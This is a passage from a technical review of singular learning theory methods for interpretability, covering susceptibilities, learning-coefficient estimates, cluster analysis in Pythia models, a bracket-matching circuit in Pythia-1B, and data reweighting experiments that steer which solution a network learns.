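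Baker and colleagues found that, for individual tokens, a head's susceptibilities had almost no correlation with the rise in loss after ablating that head. They take this as evidence that susceptibilities add information that ablation does not provide. But it also means that the "expression" interpretation lacks the support ablation would normally give it. The susceptibilities agree with known circuits in their pattern across many tokens, not in individual values.

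In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed the same measurements through training. Each token in its context has sixteen susceptibilities, one per head. They plotted these with UMAP, an algorithm that arranges points in two or three dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. At step 900, different kinds of token were mostly mixed in a thin, elongated cloud. By step 17,500, the cloud had thickened, and tokens that repeat an earlier pair had separated from word endings. The share of the repeated tokens' variance along the second principal component rose from 2.3% at step 9,000 to 6.4%, in the period when the induction circuit forms.

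The images also showed an unexpected protruding flap formed by some space and newline tokens, which the researchers named the spacing fin. Tokens further out along it tended to follow longer runs of spaces. UMAP can produce shapes that aren't in the data, so they checked that the separated group remained when they changed UMAP's neighbourhood setting, and that average susceptibilities in the original sixteen dimensions varied with the number of preceding spaces.

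*Embryology of a Language Model* suggests that the "spacing fin" in its susceptibility plots appears because the network has learned to count spaces, perhaps with many heads at once, but it doesn't identify a mechanism. Until an ablation or path-patching experiment tests this idea, the fin remains a lead for circuit researchers. The fin may also depend on the tokenizer, which often splits runs of spaces into separate tokens.

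### Does a susceptibility measure generalization?

The programme comes closest to claiming a link between mechanism and statistics in the embryology paper, where Wang and colleagues argue that a susceptibility is, up to factors of nβ, the rate at which a refined LLC changes when one continuation becomes more common. Because the LLC sets the Bayes error in Watanabe's theory, a susceptibility would measure how sensitive a component's generalization error is to one kind of token, provided that the trained parameters stay at a minimum as the data change.

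The one-weight network shows a gap in this argument. Giving extra weight h to the first kind of token changes the average loss from w² to (1 + 3h)w². The valley becomes steeper, but the exponent is still ½, so the LLC and the leading term of the Bayes error do not change. The susceptibility is still −1.5 in the table's units, because φ measures the loss on the original data while the posterior depends on the reweighted data. A susceptibility can therefore be nonzero when the steepness changes but λ does not. Susceptibilities would measure a change in generalization error only if something else linked steepness to λ, or if the reweighting changed the exponent.

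### Hundreds of clusters in Pythia

Sixteen heads and a handful of token types leave little to discover, so Gordon, Baker and colleagues (*Towards Spectroscopy*, 2026) moved to Pythia-14M, the smallest Pythia model. They computed susceptibility vectors for 780,000 tokens from 13 kinds of text and looked for clusters in the list of nearest neighbours rather than in a plot.

The algorithm looks for groups of tokens with low conductance, which is roughly the share of a group's connections that lead outside it. If a group has connections worth 4,000 in total and 1,000 of them lead outside, its conductance is 0.25. The algorithm starts from one token, ranks the others by how easily a random walk from it reaches them, and keeps the part of the ranking with the lowest conductance as a group. It then removes that group and starts again.

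This produced 510 clusters. The same token often fell into different clusters depending on its use. For example, asterisks for multiplication and asterisks for italics are in separate clusters. Different tokens with the same use shared a cluster, such as the letters h, u, y, o and w when they follow a multiplication sign. Some clusters form chains, such as those for the successive parts of an HTML tag. A language model labelled the clusters and the researchers reviewed the labels. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that described over 90% of their tokens.

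Their explanation of the clusters relies on modes, a concept from Chen and Murfet (2025), *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*. The true next-token probabilities form a table with a row for every context and a column for every token. A singular value decomposition splits this table into patterns, which are the modes. If a sentence has just ended and the next token is either a capitalized word or a new line, one pattern is the average of the two continuations and the other is the contrast between them. Contexts that always lead to a new line score high on the contrast, and contexts that could go either way score near zero.

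A token's susceptibility vector is then a weighted sum of the model's responses to these modes, minus a constant. The weights depend only on the data, and the responses depend only on the model. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore get similar vectors if the model has learned to respond to the relevant modes. The sum is a mathematical identity, so it holds for any network, trained or not. The claim that the clusters come from a few strong responses is empirical, and Gordon and colleagues cannot test it directly because nobody knows all the modes of real text.

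Chen and Murfet instead used modes to work out what an LLC estimate is sensitive to. They prove that modes below a threshold do not affect the estimate, under assumptions about how weakly a model's gradients respond to small modes. The estimate then describes the loss on a simplified version of the data, and the inverse temperature sets how much detail remains. This would explain why estimates are often stable at parameters that are not minima of the true loss, since these may be close to minima for the simplified data. It also means that a refined LLC can miss a rare pattern, even if the network has a circuit for it.

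Gordon and colleagues compared the 510 clusters with two kinds of independent evidence. One kind came from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which break a network's internal vectors into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For 259 clusters, some feature of an SAE trained on the larger Pythia-70M was unusually active on the cluster's tokens. The researchers also measured the clusters' conductance using susceptibilities from models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. It stayed well below 1, compared with about 1 for random groups of tokens.

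The second result is weaker than it looks. In any model, a random group containing a tiny fraction of 780,000 tokens has almost all its connections to tokens outside the group, so a score near 1 is guaranteed. A group of tokens that are merely the same word would probably beat that baseline too. New searches in the larger models found only 241 to 358 clusters, and Gordon and colleagues are unsure how much of the decline comes from poor sampling and how much from richer models spreading their responses over more patterns.

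### Predictions about physical systems

In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) used data with an adjustable parameter, which real text lacks. They trained a transformer to generate 16×16 grids in which each site is filled with probability h, with h ranging from 0.35 to 0.6 in the training grids. They discarded every grid whose filled sites did not connect the bottom to the top, a connection physicists call percolation.

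Hitchcock and colleagues first measured a susceptibility for the loss on all sites. It was negative below the middle value of h, positive above it, and shrank to zero as the network learned to fit the whole range. This result is not very informative about percolation, because most sites don't affect whether a path exists, and they dominate the loss. They then kept only the losses at critical sites, which must be filled for the grid to connect, given the sites already generated. This susceptibility was positive everywhere and largest at small h. They concluded that sparse grids make percolation easier to learn.

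They tested that conclusion by retraining. Networks trained on more sparse grids learned sooner to generate tall connected clusters, and those trained on more dense grids learned later. Dense grids contain taller clusters by chance, so this measure should have favoured the networks trained on them. The loss and the size of its gradient did not predict the result as cleanly, though the overlap between the gradient at a given h and the gradient at critical sites came closer. A simple argument also supports the result. When few sites are filled, the need for a path explains more of which sites are filled, so a sparse grid contains more information about percolation.

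A second network simulated particles that fall and collide in a box. This system had no natural parameter to vary, so Hitchcock and colleagues gave more weight to states with a larger total collision force. Early in training, the susceptibility of the attention heads to this change was positive, meaning that more collisions would raise the heads' expected loss. It turned negative while the error on colliding particles was falling fast. The susceptibility of the whole network stayed flat, so detecting the shift depended on measuring the heads separately. But the error on colliding particles already shows when the network learns to simulate collisions, and it is far easier to compute. Hitchcock and colleagues did not systematically test how their results depend on the sampler's settings.

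### Why geometry should reflect mechanism

All these experiments assume that how a network computes affects the loss around its parameters. This is not obvious, because the loss depends only on the network's outputs, and two mechanisms can have identical outputs. But those outputs can change differently when the parameters are slightly altered, and any effect on the surrounding loss has to come from that difference.

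Daniel Murfet and Will Troiani made this idea precise for computer programs in *Programs as Singularities* (2025). A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads symbols from a tape and changes its state according to a table. They replaced each entry in the table with a probability distribution, so that a machine could have a small probability of going to the wrong state. Machines are then points in a smooth space. The loss at each point is the squared probability of a wrong answer, averaged over inputs, so every correct machine has zero loss.

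*Interpretability for Turing Machines* (Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) works through an example in which a machine must accept a string of A's and B's, or of 0's and 1's, if it contains an A or a 0. One correct machine, M₁, stays in its starting state while it reads B's or 1's. An A or a 0 sends it to state s₁, from which it accepts. If it reaches the end of the string first, it goes to state s₂ and rejects. Accepted and rejected strings therefore pass through different intermediate states. A second machine, M₄, gives the same answers, but its accepted and rejected strings share intermediate states.

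Suppose that M₁ makes two kinds of error. On reading A in the starting state, it goes to s₂ with probability a. In s₂, it accepts instead of rejecting with probability b. The string BA should lead to acceptance, and it gets the wrong answer with probability a(1 − b), because the second error can undo the first. The string B should lead to rejection, and it fails with probability b. The average loss over these two strings is

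½ [ a²(1 − b)² + b² ]

To second order this is ½(a² + b²), in which the two errors are unrelated. They interact in the next term, −a²b, because an accepted string can reach s₂ only through an earlier mistake. The separation of M₁'s two outcomes therefore affects the loss but not its curvature at the solution, so measures based on the Hessian would not detect it.

Snikkers and colleagues prove two general results about susceptibilities. The first concerns the matrix of susceptibilities, with a row for each input and a column for each entry in the machine's table. If the machine keeps accepted and rejected strings apart, the block for accepted strings and reject-side entries has rank at most two, as does the opposite block, so the rows within each block are linear combinations of at most two patterns. The second result is that symmetries of the machine make certain susceptibilities equal. For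 example, swapping A with 0 and B with 1 throughout M₁'s table gives M₁ again, so the susceptibility of the starting state's entry for A to the string BA equals that of its entry for 0 to the string 10.

They then estimated susceptibilities for 38,019 machines that decide a set of test strings correctly. The ranks agreed with the theorem. The converse also held in this collection, since every machine with such low-rank blocks kept the two outcomes apart. These machines also clustered together when plotted by susceptibility.

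This is the strongest evidence so far that geometry can reveal mechanism, because the mechanism of every machine is known exactly and the theorems specify what to look for. However, the machines are tiny and their solutions are exact, whereas a language model's parameters do not fit anything exactly. The two theorems also do not rank the solutions. M₁ and M₄ have different susceptibilities, but determining which one the posterior favours requires their LLCs and the constant terms in their free energies.

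### Would an untrained network look the same?

Interpretability methods can find plausible structure even in networks with random weights. Susceptibilities are vulnerable to this because the effect of a weight disturbance on a token's probability depends on the fixed vector that the network uses to score that token. Occurrences of the same token may therefore respond alike and form a cluster even before training. Seven of the twelve groups that Gordon and colleagues mark on their map of Pythia-14M consist of a single repeated token.

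The splitting of one token into several clusters by use is only a partial defence. A random transformer's vectors also carry information about the tokens just before the prediction, and these differ between a token used as a multiplication sign and the same token used as an italics marker. The match with SAE features is also inconclusive. A group of one token should match any feature active on that token, and both methods could be picking up regularities of the text.

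The best available control comes from the study of the small model during training. Its susceptibilities hardly separated the kinds of token at step 900 but separated them clearly later. If the text alone produced the separation, it should have been there from the start. However, by step 900 the model had already learned which tokens commonly follow which, and the comparison covers a few broad categories rather than 510 clusters. Baker and colleagues do not list a network with random weights among their sanity checks. Applying the clustering procedure to an untrained Pythia-14M would show how many clusters appear without training, and how many of those match an SAE feature. An untrained network is far from any minimum, so its susceptibilities would lack their usual interpretation, but they could still serve as a baseline.

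### Can the posterior prefer a circuit?

A more basic objection is that a circuit's boundary depends on which heads researchers choose to include and how large an ablation effect they require. Internal model selection is between regions of parameter space, so SLT can explain why a circuit formed only if the circuit corresponds to such a region. The idealized induction circuit has a previous-token head and an induction head. The one that Baker and colleagues recovered also includes the current-token head, which the embryology paper defines as part of the circuit. Under a definition that excluded that head, the same evidence would have shown only an approximate match.

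Refined LLCs do not solve this, because the experimenter chooses the component before measuring it. The network's free energy is also not a sum of separate free energies for its circuits, as the examples of (u+v)² and a²b² show. The posterior is a distribution over settings of all the parameters together. Two networks may contain the same induction circuit in different heads, alongside different multigram heads, and so lie in different regions of parameter space, possibly with different LLCs.

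One reply is to treat a circuit as a property that many regions share and add up the posterior probability of all the regions that have it. This works when the property can be tested exactly, such as whether a Turing machine keeps accepted and rejected strings apart, or whether a small transformer trained on the parenthesis task rejects strings with badly ordered brackets. "Contains an induction circuit" is vaguer, since heads match the description to different degrees. An experimenter can use interventions to set the boundary in advance and then check whether the geometry matches it, as Ji and colleagues did with a bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B.

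## Geometry tested against a known circuit

Ji and colleagues first identified the circuit using only interventions, then compared it with the geometry of the loss. Their model, Pythia-1B, has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 components. Its developers released 154 training checkpoints, so the comparison could cover how the circuit developed as well as the finished network.

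### A task with a known algorithm

The model reads a string of nested brackets of four types, at most 16 deep, and has to predict each closing bracket. One exact method is to keep a stack, a list that adds each opening bracket and removes the most recent one at each closing bracket. The next closing bracket must match the type of the most recent bracket on the stack. The string determines the stack's contents at every position, so experimenters can test whether the network stores them.

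Pythia-1B is only moderately good at predicting closing brackets. At the end of training, its top prediction is the correct closing bracket at 59.5% of the scored positions. In 77% of its errors, it predicts an opening bracket, which is usually a legal continuation too. When only the four closing brackets are compared, it ranks the right one first 86% of the time.

### Finding the circuit

Ji and colleagues set each component's output to zero in turn and recorded how much the model's performance fell. They also started from an ablated model and restored components one at a time until it recovered 80% of its original contrast, which is the score for the correct closing bracket minus the score for a randomly chosen wrong one. They then used attention patterns, path patching and other tools to propose a role for each of 26 components. The table numbers the layers from zero.

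| Stage | Components | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MLP and all eight heads of layer 0 | Encode the current token |
| 2 | MLPs of layers 1–5, three heads in layers 1 and 2 | Update the stack |
| 3 | Five heads in layers 7, 9 and 14 | Read the type of bracket required |
| 4 | MLP of layer 11 | Turn the type into a closing bracket |
| 5 | MLPs of layers 13–15 | Shape the final prediction |

Reading a quantity out of the network's vectors does not prove that the network uses it. In strings with two bracket types, a linear formula recovered the nesting depth quite well even before training (R² = 0.864). The researchers therefore used 256 strings to estimate 24 directions in the vectors that encode the stack's contents, deleted those directions from the outputs of the stage 2 components, and tested the model on 384 new strings. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Deleting the same number of random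 directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. Deleting three answer-encoding directions from 15 later components cut it to 39.3%.

This is strong validation, though the description is incomplete. When Ji and colleagues kept only the directions they could name (for tokens, stack, position and answer) in the outputs of 24 components, 76% of the contrast remained, and the rest depends on something they have not named. They also ran these tests only at the final checkpoint, and components' roles change during training. At step 1,000, for example, ablating one layer 7 head hurt performance on strings with two bracket types, but by step 32,000 ablating it helped. A fixed list of 26 components therefore describes the end of training better than the middle.

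### One map behind both descriptions

Moving a component's parameters by a small amount u changes its output, and later layers carry that change through to the predictions. Let G(u) list the changes in the log-odds of every possible next token at every scored position. The KL divergence from the original predictions to the new ones is zero exactly where G is zero, and close to u = 0 it lies between two constant multiples of ‖G(u)‖². An intervention that copies the component's altered output into the original network gives exactly the same predictions as altering the parameters, because both act through the same later layers.

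The derivative of G is a matrix, and its rank ϱ is the number of independent ways in which the predictions respond to the component. Suppose the rank is the same everywhere near the trained parameters. Then we can choose new coordinates in which G depends only on the first ϱ of them, and the KL divergence behaves like

s₁² + s₂² + … + s_ϱ²

The volume of parameters within ε of the original shrinks like ε^(ϱ/2), so λ = ϱ/2. Each independent constraint on the component adds 1/2 to λ.

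The formula assumes constant rank, which can fail when only some parameters vary. For example, K = (y + x²)² has λ = ½. If we fix y at zero and vary only x, as a refined LLC does with a component, K becomes x⁴ and λ drops to ¼. The rank is zero at x = 0 but one at nearby points, so the formula does not apply.

A second example shows why we should not expect λ to predict the damage from an ablation. Suppose a model's output follows a bell curve with variance 1 and mean sθ, and the trained value of θ is 1. The KL divergence from the trained model is ½s²(θ−1)², so λ is ½ for any nonzero s. Setting θ to zero raises the divergence to s²/2, which is 0.005 for s = 0.1 and 50 for s = 10. The number of constraints is the same in both cases, but their strength differs by a factor of 10,000. Ji and colleagues therefore also measure the Fisher trace, which is half the sum of the curvatures in all directions.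 In this example it equals s²/2, the same as the increase in divergence from the ablation.

### Why ordinary sampling failed

A local measurement should cover parameters where the network still makes nearly the same predictions. Ji and colleagues count a displacement as local if the KL divergence stays within 0.02 nats (units of loss measured with natural logarithms), the loss changes by at most 0.1 nats, and accuracy changes by at most two percentage points. They also require that no weight matrix move by more than half its typical weight size.

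They ran SGLD with standard settings (γ = 100 and nβ = 636) on four heads, one MLP and the whole model, at four checkpoints with two chains each. None of the 48 chains ended inside the region. After 160 steps the weights had typically moved by three times their usual size. Noise alone explains this, since a step size of 10⁻⁵ spreads each weight by about 0.04 over that many steps, whatever the loss does. The gradient's effect at each step was far smaller than the noise, but it was consistent enough to fine-tune the model on the batch, so the average loss fell below its starting value. At least 21 of the 24 LLC estimates were negative.

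A stronger restraint does not fix the method. Keeping the weights within about 5% of their usual size would require a γ near 700,000. At that strength, the loss has almost no influence on the chain, which samples from the distribution set by the restraint.

Their earlier sweep, with a much weaker restraint and nβ = 1.77, shows that such estimates can instead track the trained loss. For the whole model at the final checkpoint, sampling raised the loss on closing brackets from 1.38 to 10.56 nats, close to the 10.8 nats from guessing uniformly among Pythia's 50,304 tokens. If sampling raises the loss to about the same level at every checkpoint, the estimate is roughly nβ times the difference between that level and the trained loss, so it rises whenever the trained loss falls. Over all 154 checkpoints, the whole-model estimate had a correlation of −0.99 with the trained loss.

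This could produce a pattern like the opposing staircases in earlier sections. It cannot fully explain them, because the estimate fell along with the loss during three stages of training in Hoogland and colleagues' small transformers. Even in Pythia-1B, the constant accounts for at most about half of the variation after step 2,000.

The critique applies most directly to plain SGLD. Ji and colleagues did not test the variant with RMSProp step sizes, which Urdshals and colleagues used and which Hitchcock and Hoogland found more reliable in large linear networks. But the size of those earlier estimates suggests a similar problem. At nβ = 30, an estimate in the hundreds means the loss rose by more than 3 nats on average, over thirty times what Ji and colleagues allow.

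### Measuring inside the region

Ji and colleagues kept the measurement local by drawing displacements from a narrow Gaussian and discarding those outside the region. They gave more weight to the remaining displacements that raised the KL divergence less. They measured this divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, which makes every checkpoint an exact minimum and avoids the difficulty of defining an LLC at a saddle. But the measurement then describes how strongly the model's predictions depend on its exact parameters, whether or not those predictions are right.

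A head has 2.1 million parameters and an MLP has 33.6 million, too many to write out a Fisher matrix. The researchers estimated the matrix's eigenvalues from its products with chosen vectors, for all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints. For a quadratic loss, the estimated LLC can be computed directly from these eigenvalues by adding up each direction's contribution, using the formula given earlier for the standard estimator. Here τ replaces nβ, and the restraint γ equals 1/r², where r is the width of the bell curve. When τr² is small, the total is proportional to the Fisher trace. When τr² is large, the total becomes half the number of constrained directions, those with curvature above 1/(τr²).

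The count never levels off, although the constant-rank result implies that it should do so at half the rank. It grows about fourfold for every tenfold increase in τr² between 10⁴ and 10⁶, and faster above 10⁶. The curvatures range continuously from large values down to around 10⁻⁹, so there is no natural cutoff between constrained and free directions. Any estimate of λ for these components therefore depends on the threshold the experimenter picks.

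Close to the trained parameters, curvature is also almost all there is to measure. With displacements of 2.5% of the usual weight size, the average loss matched its quadratic approximation to within 0.04%. At τr² = 10⁴, with displacements half as large, the quartic terms typically changed the estimated LLC by 0.03%. The part beyond curvature grows with distance, and was typically about 2.5% at displacements of 20% of the usual weight size and nearly 10% at 40%, where most components had some draws outside the region.

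### Changes in geometry and changes in effect

To compare geometry with mechanism, Ji and colleagues calculated the change between neighbouring checkpoints in each component's geometric measurement and in the KL divergence caused by ablating that component. They ranked the changes, removed what the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step could predict, and correlated the remainder. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always changed together, and 0 that they were unrelated. The table gives medians over components. For the last two rows, they also removed what the Fisher trace could predict.

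| Measurement | All 144 components | The 26 in the circuit | The other 118 | With the median component's ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Direction count (τr² = 10⁶) | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.12 |

The Fisher trace's correlation (0.51) is positive for 97% of components, and a second batch of brackets gave similar results. The last column weakens this result, because a component's trace correlates about as well with the typical ablation effect across the model (0.50) as with the component's own effect. The correlation with the effect of a randomly chosen other component is 0.26, so some of the agreement is specific to the component. But the correlation is barely higher for the circuit than for everything else, so someone who had only the trace could not use it to find the circuit.

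To find the source of changes in the trace, Ji and colleagues also built hybrid networks that combined weights from one checkpoint with weights from a later one. The component's own weights accounted for 21% of the change, earlier layers, which set its input, for 35%, and the rest of the network for 44%. The trace's rise late in training came from the inputs. On their own, the components' weights would have lowered it. A change in the geometry measured at a head therefore often reflects a change elsewhere in the network.

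Of these measurements, the direction count is the closest to λ, and it is specific to the component it is measured on. It correlates with ablation effects among the 118 components outside the circuit, but barely among the 26 inside it. Ji and colleagues attribute the weak correlation inside the circuit to growth in strength along directions that the predictions already constrain, as happens in the bell-curve example when s increases. This growth changes the trace but not the count.

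### A small ablation in disguise

The gain Fisher's score of 0.97 is less impressive than it looks, because the gain Fisher is itself close to an ablation. It is the curvature of the KL divergence as a component's output is multiplied by 1 + g, and Ji and colleagues computed it from values of g around ±0.0025. Zero ablation is the same operation with g = −1. The gain Fisher therefore measures the rescaled effect of removing 0.25% of the output, and its correlation with a 5% ablation is 1.00 to two decimals.

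The high figure is useful to circuit researchers because it means that the effect of slightly weakening each component predicts how the components rank by the effect of removing them entirely. The measure still implicitly replaces the ablated output with zero, since shrinking an output moves it towards zero, although Ji and colleagues say it needs no replacement value. The calculation also uses one direction out of millions and involves no volume, so it doesn't test anything specific to SLT. Once Ji and colleagues account for the gain Fisher, the trace's correlation with ablation falls from 0.51 to 0.07.

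### Heads that cover for one another

Ablating components one at a time can miss a role they share. For example, if f = a + b − ab and both a and b are trained to 1, setting either to zero leaves f at 1, but setting both to zero reduces it to 0. The eight heads of layer 0 behaved somewhat like this for part of training. At step 32,000, ablating all eight together lowered the contrast by 2.80, while the drops from ablating each one separately added up to only 0.08. By the end of training these figures were 1.56 and 1.33, so most of the redundancy had gone.

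Changes in the sum of the eight Fisher traces correlated at 0.71 with changes in the summed damage from single ablations, and at 0.03 with changes in the damage from the joint ablation. These correlations are not directly comparable, because damage was measured by KL divergence for the first and by contrast for the second. With contrast for both, the correlations are 0.22 and 0.03, and their confidence intervals overlap.

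Sampling the eight heads' parameters together does not solve the problem. The joint LLC estimate was 5.8% below the sum of the separate estimates, as the quadratic theory predicts for heads that constrain the same predictions. But ablating the heads together did more damage than the separate ablations combined. The joint estimate also rose from 1.80 at step 32,000 to 3.90 at the end, while the joint ablation effect nearly halved.

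### From synthetic brackets to real text

At the final checkpoint, the researchers ranked all 144 components by estimated LLC, this time using a sampler that accepts or rejects each move, and compared this ranking with the one from zero ablation. The rank correlation was 0.64 overall, 0.51 among heads and 0.80 among MLPs. On brackets in natural text, the overall correlation fell to 0.16 and the correlation among heads was slightly negative.

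The natural sample has only 177 scored positions, against 5,493 synthetic ones, and nobody had identified the circuit on natural text. However, the stack directions matter there too, since removing them cut accuracy on natural brackets from 83.6% to 58.2%. The severity of full ablation doesn't explain the weak correlation either, since replacing only 1% of each output gave a correlation of 0.19.

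Parameter scaling also affects the result. The figures above come from displacing each weight matrix in proportion to its typical size. When Ji and colleagues displaced all weights by the same absolute amount, the correlations became 0.86 on synthetic brackets and 0.56 on natural ones. This also changed the overall size of the displacements, so scaling may not be the only cause. A true LLC is the same in any smooth coordinates, but these estimates depend on the coordinates chosen. They also rank components almost exactly as the Fisher trace does (0.997 on the synthetic brackets).

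### What remains beyond curvature

Statisticians and engineers used Fisher information to judge which parameters matter long before anyone estimated an LLC, so SLT's distinctive contribution in Pythia-1B would have to come from the higher-order shape of the loss. For a typical single component, that part stayed below 3% at displacements of up to 20% of the usual weight size.

Pairs of components offer a little more. Ji and colleagues construct a network with two adjustable gains, a and b, whose KL divergence is

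log cosh a + log cosh b + log cosh(κab)

The Fisher matrix at the origin and λ, which equals 1, are the same for every κ. But ablating both components together causes more damage than the two separate ablations add up to, and this extra damage, log cosh κ, depends on κ. Neither curvature nor λ can therefore reveal it, but a higher-order term of the loss can. In Pythia-1B, the corresponding term for 43 pairs from the circuit correlated with the extra damage through training. After adjusting for the Fisher matrix, the median correlation on new inputs was between 0.14 and 0.16, compared with about 0.05 for matched control pairs. This signal beyond curvature is small but repeatable, and it lies in corrections to the volume law that the learning coefficient leaves out.

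Evidence for the learning coefficient itself would require a component whose loss is flat to second order in directions that matter, so that a count based on curvature differs from the true exponent. It would also require an intervention whose results match the exponent rather than the count. Ji and colleagues measured 22,176 combinations of component and checkpoint and report no such case. One could still exist where the curvature is too small for them to resolve, or in a model that has learned its task more completely than Pythia-1B has learned brackets.

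## Changing the data to change the solution

In the percolation experiment, retraining confirmed that the grids identified using susceptibilities sped up learning. Wang and Murfet generalize this into a procedure they call patterning. An experimenter chooses a change in the network's internal structure, calculates which change in the training data should produce it, and retrains the network to check.

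### Solving for the data

Put the susceptibilities in a matrix χ, with a row for each measured quantity, such as the expected loss when a single attention head varies, and a column for each kind of example. If dh lists the shifts in the data, then, apart from a constant factor, the quantities change by

dμ = χ dh

Patterning solves this equation for dh. There are usually far more kinds of example in the data than measured quantities, so many shifts in the data would produce the same change in those quantities. Wang and Murfet choose the smallest, dh = χ⁺ dμ, where χ⁺ is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse of χ.

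Suppose a head has susceptibilities of 3, 4 and 0 to three kinds of text, and we want to raise its value by 5. Shifting the data by 0.6 towards the first kind and 0.8 towards the second does this, because 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. This shift has size √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1, whereas using only the second kind would take a shift of 1.25. Shifting towards the third kind would have no effect, and changing the data cannot move a quantity that no kind of example affects.

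The equation holds for very small shifts and describes the posterior. Experiments are needed to tell whether it is also useful for large shifts and ordinary training.

### Speeding up and delaying the induction circuit

The first experiment uses the two-layer language model in which Baker and colleagues recovered the induction circuit. The second principal component picked out that circuit, and tokens that repeat an earlier pair lie at one end of the component. According to the equation, giving these tokens more weight should strengthen the circuit.

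Wang and Murfet scored tokens on this component and multiplied the loss on those with strongly negative scores, mostly repeated pairs, by 0, 1, 2 or 4. Tokens with positive scores kept their normal weight, although the equation implies changing their weight too. For each multiplier, they trained four new networks for about 20,000 steps.

With a multiplier of 0, induction heads hardly formed. With 2 or 4, they formed earlier and ended up stronger. Networks trained normally had one or sometimes two induction heads, while those with a multiplier of 4 often had three. Removing the repeated pairs had the side effect of changing the heads' susceptibilities to numbers and parts of words. In a comparison of one network per setting, the normally trained one had the lowest loss on the original text.

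The component evidently picks out the right tokens, but SLT is not needed to predict the result. An induction head lowers the loss mainly on tokens that repeat an earlier pair, so once the loss omits those tokens, the gradient does little to favour forming one. A short program could mark repeated pairs with almost no computation, whereas computing the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the network. Wang and Murfet did not compare the two methods or run a control that gave random tokens the same extra weight.

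### Choosing between two bracket rules

The result of the second experiment, which uses the parenthesis task, is harder to predict by common sense. In this task, a counting rule and a nesting rule both fit the training data and disagree only on strings such as `)(`. Wang and Murfet changed only the proportions of training strings on which the rules agree, without adding any on which they disagree.

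When two solutions fit equally well, internal model selection favours the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for strings that raise the estimated LLC of one solution more than that of the other. They measured susceptibilities to 1,024 training strings in 30 of Li and colleagues' networks, then compared the average over the three networks closest to nesting with the average over the three closest to counting. The method so far needs trained examples of both solutions before it can favour either.

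Strings at one extreme looked like `(())))`, a well-nested string followed by two extra closing parentheses. Wang and Murfet call these "almost nested" and expected them to raise the LLC of nesting. Strings at the other extreme were "almost equal", such as `)())`. Their counts of opening and closing parentheses differ by two, and closing parentheses are ahead for much of the string. Wang and Murfet expected these to raise the LLC of counting.

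They generated about 19,000 strings of each type and replaced many of the strings that a network should reject with several copies of each generated string. They trained 100 networks on each data set and tested them on the strings that separate the rules. A network that always checks nesting would reject all of these strings, and one that only counts would reject none.

| Training data | Rule the change should favour | Added type as a share of strings to reject | Mean share of test strings rejected |
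|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 31.0% |
| With "almost nested" strings | Counting | 37% | 0.4% |
| With "almost equal" strings | Nesting | 70% | 49.7% |

All 100 networks trained with the almost nested strings learned to count. The change meant to favour nesting only partly worked. If every network followed one rule consistently, the means would correspond to about 50 networks in 100 learning nesting, compared with 31 on the original data. Wang and Murfet attribute the weaker effect to how common almost equal strings already were, at about 3.7% of random strings compared with 0.5% for almost nested ones.

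They also measured the LLCs of 15 of the original networks on the new data. As intended, the almost nested strings raised the LLC of networks that check nesting and barely changed it in networks that count. The almost equal strings should have raised the LLC of counting networks, but they lowered it in all the networks, most of all in those that check nesting. The difference in LLC between the two solutions still moved in the intended direction, so the measured LLCs agreed with both retraining results even though the linear calculation had failed. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a linear approximation.

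### Can reweighting change λ?

The LLC explanation has a more basic problem. If a solution fits every string exactly, so that no nearby parameters do better on any string, then giving some strings more weight and others less multiplies K by a factor that stays between two positive constants. As in the earlier one-weight network, this changes the steepness of the loss but not the exponent λ. It can still change the estimated LLC and the constant terms in the free energy.

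Those constants could be large enough to matter. Doubling the curvature in one quadratic direction adds ½ log 2 to the free energy, so doubling it in 1,000 directions adds about 347. With 200,000 examples, a difference of 28 in λ would have about the same effect. The posterior's preference may therefore have shifted because of terms that the leading-order formula omits. Trained networks fit only approximately, so this argument does not strictly rule out a change in λ.

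A simpler explanation may be the difficulty of the strings. `(())))` breaks the nesting rule only in its last two characters, so the violation is easy to miss. An almost equal string breaks that rule for much of its length, but its counts of opening and closing brackets differ by only two, so it is hard for a network that counts. Comparing the losses of the two kinds of network on each string might have picked out the same strings without any sampling. Wang and Murfet did not test this or any other way of choosing them.

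### Influence that changes sign

Both patterning experiments fixed the data weights before training. Lee and colleagues asked whether an example's effect depends on when the network sees it. The classical influence function combines the gradients of two examples' losses through the inverse Hessian, which does not exist in a singular model. The Bayesian version is minus the covariance of the two losses over the local posterior. A negative value means extra weight on one example lowers the expected loss on the other.

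If the posterior puts probability p on the second of two solutions and the rest on the first, this covariance equals

(average covariance within each solution) + p(1−p)·Δᵢ·Δⱼ

where Δᵢ and Δⱼ are the changes in the average losses on examples i and j from the first solution to the second. Take a covariance of 0.1 within each solution, and let the second solution raise one loss by 2 and lower the other by 1. When p is near zero, the influence is about −0.1, so the examples help each other. At p = ½, the second term is −0.5 and the influence is +0.4, so each example now harms the other. Once the second solution dominates, the influence returns to −0.1.

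Lee and colleagues tested this on the linear network that learns about plants and animals. At successive points in training, they sampled around the current parameters and recorded the losses on all eight items. They compared the results with a formula derived from the network's exact learning equations, and with networks retrained without one of the items. All three methods gave influence curves with similar shapes and the same sign changes. However, the sampling results shown came from the settings that agreed best with retraining. A damped version of the classical influence function, which adds a constant to the Hessian's diagonal to make it invertible, showed a similar pattern.

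This agreement is also not a clear test of the two-solution argument. The sampler's restraint keeps it near one set of parameters, so it may never visit a second solution.

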